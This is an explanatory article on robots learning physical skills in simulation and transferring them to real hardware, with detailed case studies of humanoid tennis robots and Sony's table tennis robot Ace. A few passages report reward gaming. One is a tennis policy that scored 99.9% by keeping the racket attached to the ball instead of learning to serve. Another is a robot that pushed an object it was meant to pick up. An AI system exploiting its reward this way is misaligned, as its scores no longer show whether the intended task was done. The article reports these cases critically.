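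Every correction means training again, so training time matters. Seo and colleagues reduced it to 15 minutes for walking, using a single gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090. Most such work uses a learning method that discards each batch of practice after one use, but theirs reuses old practice many times. They also used fewer than ten reward terms, where more than twenty are common. The simulated robots had to follow changing speed commands over rough ground while the program varied their mass, friction and motor response, delayed their commands and pushed them every few seconds.

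The resulting policies ran on two makes of humanoid. In a separate experiment, which needed four larger graphics cards, a real G1 danced for more than two minutes. These real-world tests were demonstrations, so they give no failure rate. But if training a new version takes 15 minutes, setting up and watching the real robot becomes the slow part of the work.

### Where transfer works and where it fails

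Walking and flying transfer well from simulation to real robots because standard equations describe rigid bodies accurately and joint sensors give much the same readings in both. The robot can also usually correct its mistakes. For example, if it puts a foot down slightly wrong, it can compensate with the next step.

Transfer is harder when an error can't be undone. A peg that misses its hole by half a millimetre jams, and pushing harder makes it worse. Transfer is also hard when a policy depends on how things look, as OpenAI's vision network did, or when the simulator leaves something out, like the string around PAMY2's arm. For a robot in a chip factory, walking to a machine would probably transfer far more easily than fitting a new part into it.

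Soft objects are difficult to simulate, but skills that involve them can still transfer to a real robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, although their simulator couldn't model how the ball deforms. In the laboratory, the real robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average, with a loose strap connecting it to a person beside it. This was longer than the 10.7 seconds it managed in simulation, where the training program kept disturbing it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the real robot balanced for more than four minutes and coped with kicks to the ball. The poor model of the ball may have mattered so little because balancing allows constant small corrections.

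Another way to avoid the gap between simulation and reality is to leave the movements out of the training. In *CaP-X* (2026), a small language model was trained in simulation to write programs that combined ready-made tools for seeing and moving. The same tools existed on a real Franka arm, so only the model's choice of steps had to transfer. The arm lifted a cube in 84% of real attempts and stacked cubes in 76%. This method works only if someone has already built tools that can do the movement.

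### Language models that set up the training

Even with simulation, engineers still have to decide what to reward and which physics settings to vary, and they usually revise both after watching the robot fail. Much of this work is writing code, so it is a direct test of how far skill in software can speed up physical learning.

An earlier system called Eureka used a language model to write the reward functions. The model wrote several, the program trained a policy with each, and the model used the results to write better ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. But when Ma and colleagues ran a Eureka policy on a real Go1, the robot didn't move forward at all. A reward chosen only for its simulated score can favour movements that overstrain the motors.

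*DrEureka* added a request for safe and smooth movement to the instructions for the language model, GPT-4. The program also tested how far it could change each physics setting before the first policy failed, and GPT-4 then chose which settings to vary within those limits. The target speed was 2 metres per second.

| Reward and random ranges | Speed of the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Eureka's reward, no randomisation | 0.00 |
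| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka's reward, full width of the tested limits | 1.43 |
| Both designed by people | 1.32 |
| Both from DrEureka, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| Both from DrEureka, best version | 1.83 |

The third row shows that too much randomisation made the robot use more effort than it needed and move more slowly than it did with GPT-4's narrower ranges. GPT-4's explanations for its choices made physical sense. For instance, it kept bounciness low because the task didn't involve bouncing. But its general knowledge wasn't enough by itself. Without the tested limits, 15 of its 16 versions moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and many of them tripped the motors' safety cut-off.

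DrEureka's advantage over the human design is less impressive than it looks, because the human design was for a policy that could run at many speeds, while DrEureka's was for one. Ma and colleagues also found the best version only by trying all 16 on the real robot. They couldn't reliably choose it in simulation because each version had trained under different conditions. In a second task, a robot hand turned a cube almost three times as far in 20 seconds with the best version as with the human design. With the average version, it turned the cube only about 1.4 times as far and sometimes dropped it.

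Later systems automate more of the process. AnyTask (2025) has a language model write the task, the test for success and a program that demonstrates the solution. Policies trained on those demonstrations succeeded in 44% of attempts at eight real tasks. In PyRUA-DataFarm (2026), a coding agent recreates a real task in simulation after a single calibration run on the robot, then writes a program that performs it, and a video model makes recordings of the simulation look like real footage. On five tasks for a two-armed robot, policies trained on 100 of these recordings succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of demonstrations by a human operator. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting, the policies trained on recordings succeeded in 87 trials and those trained on human demonstrations in 46.

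A new task cost $21 on average in fees for the AI models, and each further recording cost 80 cents, so 100 recordings cost about $100. A shortage of demonstrations was one of the main reasons to think physical skills are hard to acquire. This result considerably weakens that reason, at least for tasks that a coding agent can rebuild and solve in simulation.

The language models judge success less well. BIRD, a 2026 comparison of 14 methods for writing rewards, looked at simulated humanoids learning to walk and crawl. Nine of 67 policies reached more than 75% of the reference score, but the two people who watched them judged all nine unnatural. AnyTask's search for a reward produced a robot that pushed an object it was supposed to pick up. Vision models don't solve this yet. On a test of whether a robot had completed its task, the best of 13 detectors had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared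 with 50% for guessing.

Properly checking a program for a robot takes far more computing than writing it. A full run of Eurekaverse, a 2024 system in which a language model designs practice terrain, takes about $15 of language-model use and 24 hours on eight professional graphics cards. It needs the graphics cards because the only way to find out whether a terrain is useful is to train a robot on it. Li and colleagues conclude that programs for robots are becoming easy to produce, while trustworthy evidence about them remains hard to get. They also cite an October 2026 survey, *Who Improves the Robot?*, which found no robot system with independently verified recursive self-improvement.

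## How well can a robot play tennis?

A good tennis player sprints at more than 6 metres per second, and the incoming ball travels at 15 to 30 metres per second, according to *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, the March 2026 paper on the LATENT system. The ball touches the strings for only a few milliseconds.

A robot has little time to measure the path of even a slow ball. A ball that starts 22 metres away and moves at 13.1 metres per second arrives after about 1.7 seconds. A sensor that takes ten readings a second detects it about 17 times, at points 1.3 metres apart. At 30 metres per second, the sensor gets about seven readings, three metres apart. Only the last few come after the bounce, which changes the ball's speed and direction, so the robot has to start moving before it can predict exactly where the ball will go.

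The racket also has to face the right way. If the ball rebounded from the strings like light from a mirror, a one-degree error in the racket's angle would turn the ball's path by two degrees. After 20 metres, the ball would be about 70 centimetres to one side of its target. A five-degree error would put it 3.5 metres off, and a singles court is just over 8 metres wide.

Good examples for a robot to copy are hard to collect. LATENT's developers think tennis is too fast for a person to demonstrate by operating a humanoid remotely. Recording human players in a real match would require cameras that cover half a court and still capture tiny wrist movements.

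### How LATENT learned

The developers, from Tsinghua University, the robot company Galbot and other institutions, recorded fragments of tennis instead. Five amateur players performed forehands, backhands, sideways shuffles and crossover steps in an area of 3 by 5 metres, less than a seventeenth of a full court. This produced five hours of unedited, unlabelled recordings. They were inaccurate at the wrist and did not show when to use each stroke.

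After converting the movements to fit the joints of a Unitree G1 humanoid, the developers trained a motion tracker, a policy that makes the simulated robot copy a recorded movement without falling over. They left out the commands to the right wrist, which holds the racket, and disturbed that wrist at random. The tracker learned to keep the rest of the body steady however the wrist moved, so a later policy could control the wrist freely.

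Next they compressed the tracker's skills. An encoder network turns the robot's current state and the next pose into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into joint commands. Training reduced two errors together:

L = λ₁ · L_action + λ₂ · L_KL

L_action is the average squared difference between the decoder's commands and the tracker's. L_KL measures how much the encoder's numbers differ from what a third network, the prior, predicts for the robot's current state. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The prior is useful because a robot halfway through a forehand should usually finish the stroke rather than start shuffling sideways.

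Finally, a high-level policy learned to play using these skills. It receives the positions and speeds of the ball and the robot. Fifty times a second, it chooses a point in the compressed space of skills and adds its own commands for the wrist:

a = [D(s, μ + λσ · tanh(u)), w]

Here a is the full set of joint commands, D is the decoder, s is the robot's state, u is the policy's choice and w is the wrist command. The prior supplies μ and σ, the average and spread of the numbers it predicts for that state, and λ is a fixed scale. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the policy can't choose a number further than λσ from the average. For example, if λ is 2 and μ is 0.2, the policy can choose any number between 0 and 0.4 when σ is 0.1, and any number between −0.8 and 1.2 when σ is 0.5. The policy therefore has more freedom where the recorded movements varied more.

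In each practice episode, the simulated robot faced eight balls, one every two seconds. It earned reward for hitting the ball and for landing it near a target, and lost reward for missing or falling. The robot received a command every 20 milliseconds. The simulator calculated the physics 2,000 times a second, because calculating it only once per command could miss the contact between ball and racket.

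Without separate wrist control, success in simulation fell from 96.5% to 82.4% on forehands and from 82.1% to 68.9% on backhands. Removing the limit on the policy's choices lowered success by only three to five percentage points, but the robot moved more jerkily and used about 70% more torque on forehands.

### LATENT on a real court

The real G1 rallied with people on a full-size court. A motion capture system used fixed cameras to track reflective markers on the robot and a ball covered in reflective tape. Over 20 trials, the robot returned 90.9% of forehands and 77.8% of backhands, which is consistent with 10 of 11 forehands and 7 of 9 backhands, or 17 returns in 20. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

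The results look close to those in simulation, but success had a different meaning in each.

| | Simulation | Real court |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as success | Landing within 2.5 m of the target | Landing anywhere in the opponent's court |
| Forehand success | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Backhand success | 82.1% | 77.8% |
| Average distance from target, forehand | 1.32 m | 3.15 m |
| Average distance from target, backhand | 1.89 m | 3.89 m |

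The developers relaxed the definition because the real shots landed less accurately. The forehand error averaged 3.15 metres, so many real returns would probably have failed the simulator's test.

The real robot did far worse when its training did not vary the ball's physics (domain randomisation). Success fell to 16.7% on forehands and 25% on backhands, which would fit 3 returns in 14 in total. When training varied the physics but did not simulate errors in the ball measurements, success was 50% on forehands and zero on backhands, which would fit 5 returns in 15.

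Bounciness shows why this variation matters. In training, the ball kept between 71% and 79% of its vertical speed when it bounced. A ball that hits the ground at a vertical speed of 6 metres per second would rise to between 0.93 and 1.15 metres. The difference is almost the width of a racket head, so a policy that had practised with only one level of bounciness could easily swing above or below the ball.

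Small measurement errors also matter, because the robot works out the ball's speed from successive positions. If two readings are 20 milliseconds apart, a one-centimetre error in one of them changes the estimated speed by half a metre per second. LATENT averages the speed over four readings to reduce this error.

### Copying professionals

*Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaPT, a system intended to make a robot play well and move like a particular professional. AdaPT learned from broadcast videos of Rafael Nadal, Roger Federer and Novak Djokovic. A planner generates the next part of a stroke, and a tracker makes the robot follow it. The planner can speed up or slow down the stroke to meet the ball, and the tracker is trained at many speeds.

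For each style, a ball machine sent 25 balls to the forehand side of a real G1 and 25 to the backhand side.

| Style | Balls hit in simulation | Real forehands hit | Real backhands hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal | 91.5% | 44% | 56% |
| Federer | 96.3% | 64% | 48% |
| Djokovic | 92.3% | 48% | 48% |

Altogether, the robot hit 77 of 150 balls and got about 31 of them over the net. High shots sometimes hit the ceiling, so Huang and colleagues couldn't reliably measure where they would have landed.

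They found several reasons for the drop. The reflective material on the ball made it bounce irregularly, and errors in predicting its path after the bounce were closely linked to misses. These errors especially hurt AdaPT because its planner uses the ball's predicted path, whereas LATENT's policy reacts to the ball's current position and speed.

Movement errors also build up. The planner generates each pose from the one before, so a small mistake can carry into the rest of the stroke. The real robot then follows the plan imperfectly. In one comparison, a version with no speed adjustment succeeded 16% of the time. Adding the adjustment to either the planner or the tracker raised success to 34%, and adding it to both raised it to 56%. Using six ordinary cameras instead of motion capture also made the estimates of the ball's position noisier and less steady.

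AdaPT can also serve. The G1 tossed the ball with a gripper and hit it in 34 of 45 attempts across the three styles. The tossed ball is easier to see than an incoming shot because it stays close and the robot controls the toss. Outdoors, the robot served using one stereo camera and a tracking device, without motion capture.

The robot's aim was much weaker. When the target was nine metres away, the average error was between 5.3 and 6.4 metres, although a separate test of the finished system gave an error of 2.1 metres. On a full-size court, a serve must travel nearly 12 metres to reach the net and land within about 18 metres of the server's baseline. The robot can hit the toss, but it is still far from serving reliably under the rules.

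### Learning from ten minutes of video

*ATHLETE* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used much less tennis data. Its strokes came from a ten-minute video of one player practising. A program joined these strokes to walking and running movements from a public collection by planning a path to the ball and finding recorded steps that matched it.

This gave the robot useful movements for many more situations. In a comparison between two libraries of 164 movements, the combined library had a suitable movement for 42.6% of incoming balls, while the original strokes covered 7.6%. A teacher policy learned to perform the combined movements at different speeds, and a student policy learned to copy it using only measurements of the robot and ball.

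In simulation, after only copying the teacher, the student hit just 1.3% of balls on its forehand side and 5.7% on its backhand side, and none of them cleared the net. It made contact about 14 centimetres from the best hitting point on the strings. After reinforcement learning with rewards for playing tennis, it hit 95% of balls, usually about 6 centimetres from that point, and got 91 to 92% over the net.

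People threw 30 balls by hand to each side of the real robot. It hit 53 of the 60, not far below the simulated rate, but only 30 cleared the net. The ability to reach the ball transferred from simulation much better than control of the shot. A racket at a slightly wrong angle still hits the ball but can send it into the net.

The longest rallies lasted five rounds with a novice and eight with a professional. The professional may have helped by sending the ball to convenient places. The motion capture area was small, 10.5 by 5.5 metres, so Tian and colleagues stopped giving extra reward for ball speeds above 3.5 metres per second towards the target, which is slow for tennis.

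### Can a robot learn without human movements?

LATENT and AdaPT report conflicting results on whether a robot can learn tennis without human movement data. In LATENT, a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without this data never learned to return the ball. In AdaPT, policies trained the same way hit 97 to 99% of balls in simulated rallies, more than AdaPT's own method did. Their returns were also quite accurate, landing 1.6 to 2.5 metres from the target on average.

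The two teams used different simulators and rewards, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The one success shows that a simulated humanoid can learn to rally without copying people, and the one failure could result from a poor choice of rewards. But Huang and colleagues' policies moved unnaturally and scored more than five times as high as AdaPT on a measure of power, so their movements could be much harder on a real robot's motors.

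Learning to serve this way failed for two of the three starting styles. With the third, based on Nadal, the policy scored 99.9% without learning to serve, because a loophole in the reward let it score by keeping the racket attached to the ball. Human movements seem most useful for finding a coordinated action that random trial and error would rarely produce, and for keeping that action within what the real body can do.

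### The effect of imperfect ball data

Motion capture gives a tennis robot much better information than it would have on an ordinary court, but it is expensive. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *POINT* that LATENT used more than 50 cameras, and that renting the venue and equipment for three weeks cost about 350,000 yuan (roughly $50,000). Their own system, also called POINT, uses one LiDAR, a device that measures distances with laser light. It stands beside the robot's playing area and takes ten readings a second. The robot's own sensors supply the rest of the information, and the balls need no reflective tape.

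Ren, Yu and colleagues built a copy of LATENT and compared it with POINT in a simulator that calculated the robot's movements and shots. They varied the quality of the information about the ball. A return counted only if it landed in the opponent's court.

| Information about the ball | LATENT copy: hit | LATENT copy: returned | POINT: hit | POINT: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and speed | 96.9% | 84.5% | 97.5% | 81.6% |
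| Simulated LiDAR readings | 87.4% | 53.9% | 96.1% | 79.0% |
| LiDAR recordings of real flights | 58.5% | 12.0% | 78.5% | 29.9% |

The first two rows use the same ball flights, so the LATENT copy's fall from 84% to 54% comes from poorer sensing alone. The errors in each reading were small, typically about a centimetre in position and two milliseconds in timing, and the readings arrived 5 to 15 milliseconds late. But the readings came only ten times a second, while the robot needed an estimate 50 times a second.

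The third row is also harder because it uses different flights, with balls arriving up to 2.35 metres to the robot's side, so we can't attribute the whole fall to 12% to sensing. The LATENT copy had trained with the same mixture of exact, simulated and recorded data as POINT, so a lack of practice with imperfect data doesn't explain the fall.

POINT's main advantage is that it chooses when to hit the ball. If the robot commits itself early, it may be acting on a bad prediction. If it waits for more readings, it has less time to move and swing. POINT considers contact times between 0.22 and 1.6 seconds ahead, and a network trained on successful attempts picks out the most promising. A second network predicts what would happen with each, and POINT gives the plan a score:

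score = P(hit) · P(return if hit) − 0.1 · P(fall)

Suppose one plan gives the robot a 95% chance of hitting the ball, a 60% chance of returning it if it hits, and a 2% chance of falling. That plan scores 0.568. A plan to hit the ball later, with corresponding chances of 85%, 80% and 10%, scores 0.67. POINT would choose the second plan, although it makes the robot more likely to miss the ball.

Most of the gain comes from the first network. With simulated LiDAR readings, the robot returned 45.7% of balls when it hit them as early as possible. Learned timing raised this to 77.2%, and predicting the result of each plan raised it to 79.0%. Choosing when to swing can therefore compensate for a lot of uncertainty about the ball.

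Predicting the ball's path also requires a model of the bounce. Ren, Yu and colleagues tested POINT on real flights, using the first reading after a bounce to predict the ball's position 0.2 seconds later. The average error was 17 centimetres. Without a model of the bounce, the program continued the ball's old path through the ground and was wrong by more than three metres.

They then tested the G1 on a full-size outdoor court. A launcher 20 to 25 metres away sent it 20 balls at about 13.1 metres per second. The robot hit 14 and returned 4, which is consistent with a true return rate of anywhere from 8% to 42%. Poor sensing was one difficulty, but wind also disturbed the balls, and slippery mats that protected the court limited the robot's movement.

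| System | How the balls arrived | Ball tracking | Hit | Cleared the net | Landed in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATENT | Rally with a person | Motion capture | Not reported | Not reported | 17 of 20 |
| AdaPT | Ball machine | Motion capture | 77 of 150 | 31 of 150 | Not reported |
| ATHLETE | Thrown by hand | Motion capture | 53 of 60 | 30 of 60 | Not reported |
| POINT | Ball machine, outdoors | One LiDAR | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

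The counts for LATENT and AdaPT come from their published percentages. A ball thrown gently by hand is much easier to return than one from a machine 20 metres away, so the table isn't a ranking.

A policy can also fail when the incoming balls differ from those it practised with. Ren, Yu and colleagues tested ATHLETE's published policy in ATHLETE's own simulator but with POINT's ball flights, and it hit only 2.3% of balls, even with exact ball data. After they adapted and retrained it, it hit 89.6% but returned only 6.3%. They don't treat these results as a measure of how well ATHLETE performs in its own setting, where the balls travel shorter distances.

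### Seeing the ball from the robot's head

An independent player would need to carry its own sensors. Ren, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *CyboRacket*, put a camera that also measures depth on the head of a G1. A program finds the ball in the picture and calculates its sideways position from:

X = (u − c) · Z / f

Here u is the ball's horizontal position in the image, c is the image centre, f is the camera's focal length in pixels and Z is the measured depth. A 5% error in depth therefore causes a 5% error in sideways position. For a ball ten metres away, the estimated distance is also off by half a metre.

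CyboRacket uses successive readings of the ball's position and equations for gravity and air resistance to predict the ball's path, then sends the planned movement to a ready-made whole-body controller. In simulation, the robot hit 15 of 20 balls and returned 14. Using only its head camera, the real G1 hit balls from a machine, but there is no published success rate for this demonstration.

Braicu, DelPreto and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving and Predicting Dynamic Sports*, measured how hard this view is to interpret. They recorded 85 rallies with a camera on an expert player's head and used other cameras around the court to work out the ball's true position. They trained several general-purpose vision models to interpret the head camera's footage.

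The best model's estimate of the ball's position was off by 0.54 metres on average. The lowest average error in predicting when the player would hit the ball was 0.14 seconds, in which a ball at 13.1 metres per second travels 1.8 metres. All the models were much better at predicting whether the next stroke would be a forehand or a backhand, and were right at least 98% of the time.

Extra information about depth cut the error in the ball's estimated position by 50 to 60%, so better depth sensing would help a lot. The average errors also include moments when the ball was still far away, and the error shrank as the ball approached the player. A robot could start moving on a rough estimate and correct its swing later. Its final estimate would still have to be much more accurate than these averages, because the racket has to meet the ball within centimetres.

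### The match against Zheng Jie

On 22 August 2026, a Galbot humanoid called Xingzai played the former tennis champion Zheng Jie at the opening of the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes a mixed doubles exchange followed by singles. Xingzai played forehands and backhands, moved around the court and dealt with slices and spin. A high, looping ball put it off balance and it fell on its back, but it got up within seconds.

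China News Service (2026), in *当机器人在“冰丝带”挥拍*, reports that the robot also served, received serves and volleyed. It says Xingzai kept up a rally of more than 100 shots against two people, which it calls a world record. Libertad Digital's *Hito de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) repeats the claim of more than 100 consecutive exchanges. Galbot's staff told 香港中通社 (2026), for *北京見聞*, that the robot decided its movements on the spot and wasn't following a prepared routine.

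Neither China News Service nor 香港中通社 gives a score or names a winner, and 中国青年网's *从AlphaGo到AstraTennis* (2026) calls the event an exhibition match. The reports are good evidence that the robot can rally with a skilled player who varies the shots, but they don't establish that it can win points against someone trying to beat it.

IT之家 (2026), in *全球首款全自主打网球机器人亮相*, reports that Xingzai has a forehand success rate of 90.9% and uses the LATENT algorithm. The March experiment had the same figure, which fits 10 successes in 11 forehands, so the two are almost certainly one result. But the March robot was a G1, about 1.35 metres tall, whereas IT之家 gives Xingzai's height as about 1.75 metres. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how well the larger robot played in August.

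A 90.9% success rate also fits poorly with the reported rally. In a rally of 100 shots, the robot has to make about 50. If each had a 90.9% chance of success, independently of the others, the robot would make all 50 less than 1% of the time. To have an even chance of making all 50, it would need a 98.6% success rate. Xingzai had probably improved since March, or its opponents were sending it easier balls, or both.

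How the robot senses the ball is less clear. IT之家 reports that a two-camera vision system locks on within a tenth of a second to balls travelling faster than 50 kilometres per hour. 腾讯财经's *全程直播！银河通用实现全球首次机器人自主网球赛！“AstraTennis时刻”正式到来* refers only to a "perception system" and doesn't specify where its sensors were. If the robot relied on its own two cameras, that would be a large advance on LATENT's motion capture, but the reports don't provide the details or test results needed to judge this.

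The speed of the balls is uncertain. One figure is 50 kilometres per hour (about 14 metres per second), similar to POINT's outdoor test. But 香港中通社 describes balls arriving at more than 100 kilometres per hour (28 metres per second), which would have given the robot half as much time to react.

### From returning a ball to winning a match

Returning one ball, keeping a rally going and winning a match are different achievements, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

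| Level of skill | What robots have shown |
|---|---|
| Returning a ball | Demonstrated on real courts, much more reliably with motion capture than with one LiDAR |
| Rallying | Demonstrated with amateurs and professionals, with a reported rally of more than 100 shots |
| Serving | Demonstrated, but AdaPT's measured accuracy was poor |
| Winning points | Not established by the published results or match reports |
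| Playing at professional level | Not demonstrated |

A friendly rally tests control and endurance, but both players want the ball to come back. An opponent who wants to win aims where the robot can't easily reach. In POINT's simulated tests with recorded ball flights, the robot returned 47.7% of balls that arrived 35 centimetres to its side, 33.2% at 1.35 metres, and 8.6% at 2.35 metres. A singles court extends just over four metres on either side of its centre, so an opponent would have plenty of room to aim wide of the robot.

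Winning points also requires choosing shots that are difficult for the opponent. LATENT was trained only to return balls launched by a program. Its developers suggested that reaching professional level might require training simulated players against each other, so that each learns to respond to the other's game. Galbot appears to have done this. China News Service reports that the match robot practised against simulated opponents of different abilities, and 腾讯财经 says that tactics emerged from this training. Neither report gives results that distinguish good tactics from simply returning the ball.

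Playing at professional speed would make every part of the task harder. A leading male player's first serve often leaves the racket at more than 50 metres per second, over three times the 15 metres per second that LATENT's paper highlights. Without air resistance, a ball at that speed would travel the length of the court in less than half a second. A robot with a sensor like POINT's would get four or five readings before it had to hit the ball.

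中国青年网 says Xingzai has the ability of a tennis veteran, but scored matches would test that much better than an exhibition. Players of known ability could serve, aim for the corners and try to win, while the robot used only sensors it could carry onto an ordinary court.

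## Does winning at a racket sport take a body built for it?

LATENT, AdaPT and POINT all play tennis with a ready-made body, the Unitree G1, so their developers could improve the software and the sensors but not the body. Sony AI instead designed its table tennis robot, Ace, from the ground up. Its engineers developed the arm, cameras and training to suit one another, much as a chip company might develop a chip and its programs together. Peter Dürr and colleagues described an early version in "Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot" (*Nature*, 2026). By April 2026, Ace had beaten eight professionals.

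Other teams have taught general-purpose humanoids to play table tennis and badminton. Comparing their results with Ace's gives some idea of how much a specialised body helps.

### Ace's arm and cameras

Ace has no legs. According to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, its arm has two sliding joints and six rotating ones, and ends in a racket and a cup that holds the ball for one-armed serves. Dunham (2026), reporting for Reuters, quotes Dürr as saying that eight joints is the minimum for competitive shots. Three put the racket in the right place, two point its face in the right direction, and three control the speed and strength of the shot. Two are enough to point the face because spinning a flat racket about its centre makes no difference to the ball.

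A lighter arm accelerates faster with the same motors, so Sony's engineers used topology optimisation, in which a program finds where a part can lose material without losing stiffness. Stiffness also helps with training, because a policy trained in simulation relies on the real arm moving as predicted.

Nine ordinary cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, but that is too slow to measure the fastest spin. A table tennis ball can turn more than 160 times a second. At 160 turns a second, it turns 288 degrees between two pictures, which looks the same as 72 degrees in the opposite direction.

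Ace measures spin with three event-based cameras, in which each pixel reports only changes in brightness and can do so within a thousandth of a second. Moving mirrors and an adjustable telephoto lens keep the cameras aimed at the ball (Sony AI, 2026). The system tracks the logo printed on the ball to measure its spin up to 700 times a second.

Spin matters so much because the ball's surface can spin as fast as the ball travels. The ball is 40 millimetres across, so at 160 turns a second its surface moves at 2π × 0.02 × 160, or about 20 metres per second, which is also the speed of a hard shot. When the surface grips the table or racket, the spin changes the speed and direction of the bounce. In its first official matches, Ace returned more than 75% of balls at spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second.

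### How Ace learned

Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, through reinforcement learning, practicing from situations in recorded human games. During training, the critic had information about the ball that the policy lacked. Dürr had doubted that this would work for a physical robot, but the policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path, and it ran on the real arm without further training. It can adjust a swing 1,000 times a second.

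A separate part of the program chooses what kind of shot to play and varies the choice so that opponents can't predict it. Serves came instead from a genetic algorithm, which tries many movements, keeps the best and varies those. The engineers then had to test each promising serve on the real robot.

Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes how improving one part of the system improved the others. More accurate cameras gave the team cleaner data for its model of the ball's flight. A better model produced a stronger robot, which could play stronger people, and their faster shots gave the team new data. The team didn't discover that its simulator overestimated air resistance at very high speeds until opponents began hitting harder smashes. Shots that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality.

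### Ace's matches

Sony distinguishes elite players from professionals. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) defines elite players as those with more than ten years' experience who train 20 hours a week on average.

| Date | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | Beat three, lost to two |
| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost to both, but won one game |
| December 2025 | Two elite players | Beat both |
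| December 2025 | Two professionals | Beat one, lost to the other |
| February to April 2026 | Eight professionals | Beat seven at least once |

Ace's serve was already strong in April 2025. Ace won 16 points directly from serve against the elite players, who together won eight that way.

The last row needs qualification. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the share of matches Ace won in each session. Ace won every match against three of the four women. Against the fourth, it lost a quarter of the matches in their first session and none after that. It won all its matches against one of the four men, half against another, a third against another and none against the last. Sony ran five of the nine sessions internally, without outside umpires. However, Ace beat all four professionals it played with umpires present, including Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in the world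 among women.

Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace in April 2026, thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She said it made no mistakes in a steady rally, but that a man with more power or a better serve might beat it. Her assessment fits the results, but it is one player's estimate after a first meeting.

Sony AI attributes the improvement since the *Nature* paper mostly to retraining. It doubled the size of the policy network and made the critic eight times as large. Ace also practised against shots from its earlier matches and received a reward for moving early to where it would hit the ball. Sony AI varied the toss in simulation to find serves that would work on the real arm, so fewer failed in testing.

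But the engineers changed the body too. They removed more than four kilograms from its base and fitted stronger motors to the first two joints, which let Ace play more aggressively and put more spin on the ball. They also cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Because the team made all these changes together, we can't tell from the match results how much each contributed.

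### What opponents lack, and what they exploited

In April 2025, Ace took 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to response, while an elite player takes about 230. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in Ace's response time and 4.6 metres in the player's, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table. Against the fastest shots, a person has to start moving before the opponent hits the ball. Ace can wait until the ball has been hit, and can still respond if it clips the net and changes direction.

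A person also has only two eyes, both on the same side of the table. *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes John Billingsley, who pioneered robot table tennis contests in 1983, as saying that Sony went at the task "mob-handed". He thinks the robot's all-seeing cameras leave a human little chance.

People normally use an opponent's body and mood to guess the next shot, but Ace gives few such cues. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it in December 2025, couldn't tell which shots it had trouble with. Hirano said it reaches the right place early, stops and then hits, so its movement doesn't reveal where the ball will go.

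Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien that the team limited the robot's speed and reach to levels comparable to those of a skilled athlete. He said it would be easy to build a superhuman machine that sucked in the ball and fired it back faster than anyone could return it. With enough freedom to design the body, engineers could win without solving most of the problem of skilled play.

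Opponents did find weaknesses. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both won and lost against Ace, noticed that it returned complicated spin with complicated spin of its own. But when he used a "knuckle" serve, which has almost no spin, Ace returned a simpler ball that he could attack. He thought this was the main reason he won.

Ace also tends to hit the ball soon after it bounces, even when stepping back would allow a better shot. Nobody programmed this habit, and Dürr worries that it limits the variety of Ace's play. The later version matches professionals for speed but can't produce their most extreme spin. Ace's planning over a whole match also needs work, and Dürr says professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent.

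### Google's earlier robot

In 2024, David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a table tennis robot that played at the level of a human amateur. It won 13 of its 29 matches, beating every beginner but losing to all the advanced players. *Robot Server* describes how the robot simplified the game by treating a match as a series of short exchanges. Each began when the opponent hit the ball and ended when the robot returned it or the ball went out of play.

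The robot's body was a standard factory arm, the ABB IRB 1100, mounted on rails, according to *Un proyecto para construir un robot que juegue al tenis de mesa* (Alvy, 2025). The arm has six rotating joints and the rails added two sliding ones, so the robot had the same number and kinds of joints as Ace. Joint layout therefore can't explain why Ace plays so much better.

Dürr's explanation is that earlier teams bought good cameras and ready-made robots but did little to improve either. Sony built a faster arm, measured spin directly and modelled the ball and the arm more accurately. Even the cup made a difference, because Google's robot couldn't serve and its opponents always had to.

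### The same game on two legs

HITTER, a humanoid table tennis system from 2025, kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person. Alvy (2025), in *Un robot humanoide que juega al tenis de mesa bastante decentemente*, compares it to a decent beginner and reports that it handles balls faster than 5 metres per second. Professional shots can be four times as fast. One of HITTER's programs predicts the ball's path and chooses where to hit it. A second, trained by reinforcement learning, moves the whole body to that point.

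HITTER relied on motion capture, as most of the tennis robots did. *SMASH* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the cameras onto the robot, a Unitree G1. The system estimates the positions of the ball and the robot more than 50 times a second. This is difficult because the ball is small and blurs easily, and the cameras shake whenever the robot moves. Without outside equipment, SMASH could play outdoors and return several balls in a row.

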